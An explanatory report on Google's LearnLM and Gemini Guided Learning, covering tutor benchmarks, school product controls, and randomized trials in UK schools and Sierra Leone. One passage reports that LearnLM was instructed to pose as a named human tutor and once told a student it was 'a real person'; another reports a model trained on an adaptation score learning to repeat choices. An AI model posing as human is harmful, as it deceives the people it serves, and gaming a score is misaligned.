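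Gemini has had mixed results in comparisons with rival models. Human judges in *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026) rated both Gemini and ChatGPT "satisfactory" overall and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, "partially satisfactory". Gemini did worst of the three at choosing an opening question for a Socratic dialogue. An automated judge in *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) scored single replies to students' mistakes and ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first with 82.9%, ahead of newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 63.5% of Gemini's replies met the judge's standard for giving the student a clear next step.

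Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz's audit, *The learner who does not learn* (2026), raises doubts about expert ratings. They chose Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview because Gemini incorporates LearnLM, and asked it to plan five activities for each of 2,000 invented learners. They then scored how well its choices suited each learner, from −1 to +1. Gemini averaged +0.29 and did barely better than chance at deciding how much support to give.

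Thirty-one trained educators rated 38 of the plans. The plans with the lowest adaptation scores received an average rating of 4.46 out of 5, and those with the highest received 4.39. Nine in ten ratings were a 4 or a 5, and the educators did not agree on which plans were better. The researchers then trained another model to raise the adaptation score, but it learned to repeat the same choices in all five activities. The average rating of the weakest plans fell to 3.03, although vaguer descriptions may have caused part of the drop. Educators can therefore recognise poor plans, but their ratings do little to distinguish between plans that all look competent. Google's direct comparisons partly avoid this problem because a judge has to say which of two tutors was better.

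The largest independent comparison is less favourable to Gemini than the arena was. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 51 expert tutors made 2,028 comparisons of study plans and practice problems that models including Gemini 3.1 Pro produced for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Anthropic's models did best on both tasks, and in recorded sessions they more often showed the teaching behaviours the researchers were looking for. But the researchers deliberately gave every model two prompts with little guidance, so they did not test how well Gemini follows detailed teaching instructions, which LearnLM was trained to do.

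Northcutt and colleagues also measured what students learned. Some models with poor teaching ratings produced gains on the GRE questions as large as those from human tutors. The researchers suspect that fast replies help explain this, because students who waited less wrote more messages and, in the mathematics sessions, also completed more practice problems correctly.

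## Guided Learning in Google's products and the classroom trials

The LearnLM work reaches students most directly through Guided Learning, which Google added to the Gemini app in August 2025. In *Guided Learning in Gemini*, Heymans (2025) compares how the app handles a physics homework problem with and without the feature. Ordinary Gemini gives the information immediately, while Guided Learning starts with a step-by-step breakdown. Guided Learning also asks open-ended questions, adapts its explanations to the student, and can add diagrams, videos and quizzes. A student who types in 3x + 5 = 20 should get a question about the first step instead of the answer, x = 5.

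Heymans, a Google vice president, writes that Guided Learning relies on the LearnLM abilities already built into Gemini, but she does not explain how. Since LearnLM trained Gemini to follow teaching instructions, Guided Learning probably gives Gemini instructions that Google wrote.

Students still have to choose Guided Learning. According to Heymans, learners told Google they wanted to get from quick answers to deep understanding but did not always know how. The feature suits those learners well, but it does less for a student who only wants a quick answer, because the same app still provides one. Teachers can post a link to Guided Learning in Google Classroom, the company's website for setting and collecting schoolwork, but students don't have to stay in that mode.

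### Classroom, Search and the new school controls

On 3 November 2026, Google began adding Guided Learning to Classroom worldwide, starting with schools that had already enabled Gemini, according to *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026). The company also announced a pilot in Google Search for student accounts at selected American schools, to start later that month.

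The Search version will start automatically when Google's systems detect "certain types of homework help", according to Google's explanation quoted in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026). A student who pastes in a physics problem or asks for help with a book report will see prompts for working through it. This could reach students who would never select Guided Learning themselves, but it depends on software recognising homework from a search query. It also covers only school accounts, so a student could avoid it by using a personal one.

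In the same announcement, Phillips said Google would change the default for American primary and secondary (K-12) schools. Google will keep Gemini, Gemini in Classroom, the note-taking tool Gemini Notebook, and Google Search "entirely off" for these students' school accounts unless an administrator enables them. The change has not yet taken effect. Rojas, citing the New York Times, reports that Google expects to introduce it in early 2027.

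The new control is less flexible because it includes Search. Jiang (2026), in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*, describes it as an "on/off" switch. Holt (2026), in *Google says students in schools that ban AI won't have access to Search*, reports that students at a school that bans the AI tools will lose Search too. Phillips explained in an interview quoted by Rojas that the two are "deeply integrated". Schools gain a clear right to refuse the AI tools, but a district that wants web search without AI will have to get it from another company.

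Google says it acted after listening to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers. Two months earlier, the two largest American school districts had announced limits on students' use of generative AI. Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026) that New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools and that Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. These decisions may have influenced Google, but the timing does not prove it.

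### The Eedi trial

Google's evidence that its AI helps students learn comes mainly from two randomized trials. The earlier trial ran on Eedi's mathematics platform from May to June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. The LearnLM team and Eedi describe it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025).

Eedi's lessons consist of short units of multiple-choice questions. Each wrong option matches a known misconception, so a wrong answer suggests what the student has misunderstood. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a fixed written hint after a mistake and 74 to receive tutoring by text chat. For each tutoring session, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor working alone or a version of LearnLM based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a human tutor checking every draft LearnLM wrote.

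Tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts with no edits or changes of one or two characters. Eedi gives 82.3% in its press release, which does not match the paper. A later review found no harmful content but five factual errors. In one, LearnLM asked a student for three numbers when there were only two. In another, it put the Chinese word for "triangle" into an English message.

The error rate was low partly because Eedi's system instruction gave LearnLM the question, the correct answer and an explanation of the student's likely misconception. The researchers acknowledge that such clear-cut material is rarely available in subjects such as history and literature.

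The students then did as follows, after adjustment for their earlier performance:

| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when retrying the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct on at least one later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Correct on the first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat written hints at correcting the original mistake, but the comparison between the two is less certain. On the next topic, students did 5.5 percentage points better after supervised LearnLM sessions than after sessions with a human tutor alone. Under the researchers' statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between −1.4 and +12.4 points (the 95% credible interval), which includes a small advantage for the human tutors. The probability that supervised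 LearnLM was better is 93.6%.

The outcome is also narrow because it depends on a single four-option question, which the student answered on the same day as the tutoring. Because the platform chose a new kind of tutor for each session, the trial could not measure the effect of working with LearnLM for weeks.

Tutors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's drafts, so the students' results reflect the tutors' judgement as well as LearnLM's output. The same tutors also worked in the sessions without LearnLM. Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had learned from LearnLM's approach, and if they used what they learned when tutoring alone, the measured difference between the two kinds of session would have shrunk.

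#### Frustrated students and hidden AI

All five interviewed tutors said that LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. One said that students often "just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question. Of all edits, 44.3% changed the pace of the conversation, usually to let a student move on, while 33.6% made a message clearer and 19.5% changed its tone. These findings support the LearnLM team's argument that students are less willing to tolerate Socratic questioning from a machine than from a teacher they trust.

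The instruction was partly at fault. When a student had the right answer, it allowed LearnLM either to offer to return them to the lesson or to "dig deeper" in case they were guessing. A person can often tell from a student's replies which is better, but the instruction gave no rule for deciding. It also called for "a creative variety of emojis", which tutors then spent time deleting. LearnLM was following the instruction in both cases, so following it more closely would not have helped.

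The instruction also required LearnLM to pose as a named tutor and never use the words "bot" or "AI". One sample reply reminded a rude student that they were speaking to "a real person". The researchers had told students that tutors might rely on AI, and a person did approve each message. Hiding the difference between sessions also made the comparison fairer. But Jurenka, whom the paper lists as a core contributor, thinks an AI tutor should remain recognisably a tool, and the disguise fits poorly with that view.

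#### What came next

In Eedi's November 2025 press release, its chief executive, Ben Caulfield, called the research "the first definitive proof" that AI can safely deliver tutoring of the same quality at scale. In its newsletter, Eedi correctly described the research as "a small first study" and not definitive proof. Jurenka was also more careful than Caulfield. In the press release, she called the findings a milestone but said the next step was to go "from an exploratory pilot to a large-scale trial".

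That trial began in April 2026, again with Google DeepMind. Eedi's *Launched* reports that it involves 1,525 students at ten UK schools. Each student stays in one group throughout, and the main outcome is a standardised mathematics test from another company. These two features fix weaknesses of the first trial. Each group receives either written and video material, a human tutor, supervised AI, or supervised AI with information about the student's past work.

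The new trial still has no group that works with unsupervised AI. The researchers also chose its size mainly to compare the two AI groups, according to *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026). Eedi promised results for summer 2026, but none appear to have come out by early December.

A larger trial of Eedi is running in the 2026–27 school year, with about 5,900 students in 236 UK classes, according to J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026). The registration lists Harvard University as the lead investigator's affiliation and the end of 2027 as the closing date. The trial will test Eedi as a whole, so its results may reveal little about LearnLM.

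### The Sierra Leone trial

The second trial tested Guided Learning itself. The LearnLM team ran it with Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for children who are learning least, and published the results in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Google.org and the Gates Foundation supported the work. Jurenka is again a core contributor, but her colleague Kevin McKee led the report's preparation.

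The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose about half the classes to use Guided Learning, and the rest had ordinary lessons. They asked teachers of the chosen classes to use it in two of the four weekly lessons for eight weeks, a total of 12 hours.

In these lessons, teachers introduced the topic, gave students a starting prompt, and had them work in pairs on a shared tablet or computer. A class discussion and a summary followed. Teachers of both groups attended the same day of training before the researchers told them which classes would use Gemini. Partway through the trial, Google updated the app from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro.

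#### The main result

An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, tested the students before and after. Students in the Guided Learning classes finished 0.258 standard deviations (SD) ahead of the others, after adjustment for their starting scores. A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and a gain of this size would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. This "intent-to-treat" comparison covers everyone in the assigned classes whom the researchers could analyse, however much they used Gemini. Including both keen and reluctant users preserves the benefit of random assignment.

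The p-value is 0.029, meaning that if Guided Learning had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the trial provides fairly good evidence of a benefit but only an imprecise estimate of its size.

The result also depends somewhat on the method. Without adjusting for starting scores, the difference was 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. Adjusting for them is reasonable here because the Guided Learning group happened to start behind. Comparing each group's improvement gives a larger difference of 0.317 SD.

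#### From standard deviations to years

Google's announcements convert 0.258 SD into 1.2 to 1.7 years of learning. The conversion uses a published estimate of how much students in low- and middle-income countries usually progress in a year. Working backwards, that estimate must be between about 0.15 and 0.21 SD:

0.258 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 1.2 years and 0.258 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.7 years.

The number of years is therefore large partly because normal progress is so slow. Students did not cover more than a year of the syllabus in eight weeks. Those in ordinary lessons improved by only 0.007 SD over the trial, which is practically nothing. The conversion also hides the uncertainty, since the confidence interval runs from about a tenth of a year to more than three years.

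Half of the test questions covered material taught during the trial. A test this close to the lessons may show larger gains than the broader tests used for such yearly estimates, which is another reason to prefer the figure in standard deviations.

#### The larger figure for heavier users

Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* reports that students who reached the recommended amount of use saw "even bigger gains of +0.38 standard deviations". The researchers did not measure those students separately, although the wording suggests they did. A separate measurement could have been misleading, because classes that used Gemini more may also have had better teachers or a more reliable internet connection.

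The researchers instead used the random assignment to estimate the effect. About 69% of students in the Guided Learning classes reached 12 hours, and nobody in the other classes was supposed to use Gemini at all. If the whole average gain came from that 69%, their own gain would be roughly

0.258 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.37 SD,

which is close to the published 0.380. This is largely the same evidence on a different scale, and the p-value is again 0.029. The calculation also assumes that students who used Guided Learning for fewer than 12 hours gained nothing from it. If they learned something too, 0.380 is too high.

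The same problem affects the claim in *Teaching with Gemini* that students benefited more the more they used it. The estimate of 0.016 SD per hour is the overall gain spread across the hours of use, so it does not show whether a fifteenth hour helps as much as the first.

#### Missing students and unequal gains

The main result is based on the 1,423 of 1,763 students who took both tests. Of the rest, 124 took the first test but not the second, and more than 200 joined too late for the first. Follow-up was slightly higher in the Guided Learning classes (93.3%) than in the comparison classes (90.7%). Students with low starting scores were somewhat more likely to miss the second test, so losing more students may have left the comparison group slightly stronger. The missing data are a modest weakness and probably do not explain the gain.

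More importantly, the estimated effect was larger for students with higher starting scores, rising by 0.195 SD for each additional standard deviation. A student who began one standard deviation above the middle would gain about 0.45 SD, while a student equally far below it would gain about 0.06 SD. Ghahramani (2026) acknowledges this "achievement gap" in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, and the LearnLM team says it wants students with lower starting scores to gain more.

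Grade 8 students gained about 0.35 SD with Guided Learning, while grade 7 students did 0.078 SD worse with it than without it, according to the technical report's appendix. The overall gain came entirely from grade 8. Only 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7, so another trial may not reproduce the negative result. Neither Ghahramani nor Google's May announcement mentions the difference between grades.

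Google also says that students improved at topics "like fractions, exponents and prime numbers". The researchers had planned to estimate the effect on each area of mathematics but dropped the analysis because the test had too few questions on each one. The trial therefore supports a claim about overall mathematics scores but not about particular topics.

#### What produced the gain?

The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, with no other AI model or computer program. The Guided Learning classes used Gemini, but they also got devices, worked in pairs, followed a new lesson structure and had the excitement of something new. Any of these could have contributed to the results. The LearnLM team accepts much of this, calling the intervention "an integrated approach" in which teachers were essential. A useful further trial would give the comparison classes the same devices and lesson structure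 with ordinary practice software.

In the conversations, Gemini behaved as Google intended. It asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%, according to an analysis by another Gemini model. Ghahramani treats a fall in requests for solutions as "proving students didn't just want answers". The fall does not prove that, because the researchers had locked the accounts to Guided Learning and teachers supplied the opening prompts. Students may have learned that asking for answers did not work.

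Teachers were enthusiastic, and several said they had learned new ways to explain familiar topics from Gemini. They also described problems that would affect a wider rollout. Eleven said that weak reading and writing held students back, and nine mentioned unreliable internet or power. Some complained that Gemini's replies were too long or that it gave different pairs different questions, which made it hard to teach the class together. One described students "calling from all angles" for help. Each school also had a field monitor to charge devices and fix faults, which most schools would not have.

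Google has since released early results from another trial, at the University of Tokyo. More than 300 students studied statistics for half a day, according to Rojas. Those with standard online resources improved by 5.3 percentage points, and those who also had Guided Learning improved by 8.1. This trial is a fairer test of what the software adds, but it was very short and involved university students. Google had not published the full report when it briefed journalists.

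### Evidence from outside Google

Trials of this kind are still rare. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect, Education Week reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026). An earlier Stanford review found 20 such studies among more than 800 papers, and Eedi says its 2025 trial was one of them.

Across the 52 studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Eedi cites a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which students improved while using an unrestricted AI tutor, then did worse without it than students who had never had AI.

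This evidence supports the idea behind Guided Learning, and the gains in Sierra Leone are consistent with it. But Google helped design and run both of its main trials, and both imposed limits on students that the ordinary Gemini app does not. On Eedi, a tutor checked every message. In Sierra Leone, a teacher led the lesson and students could not leave Guided Learning, whereas a student doing homework alone can switch back to ordinary Gemini and ask for the answer.
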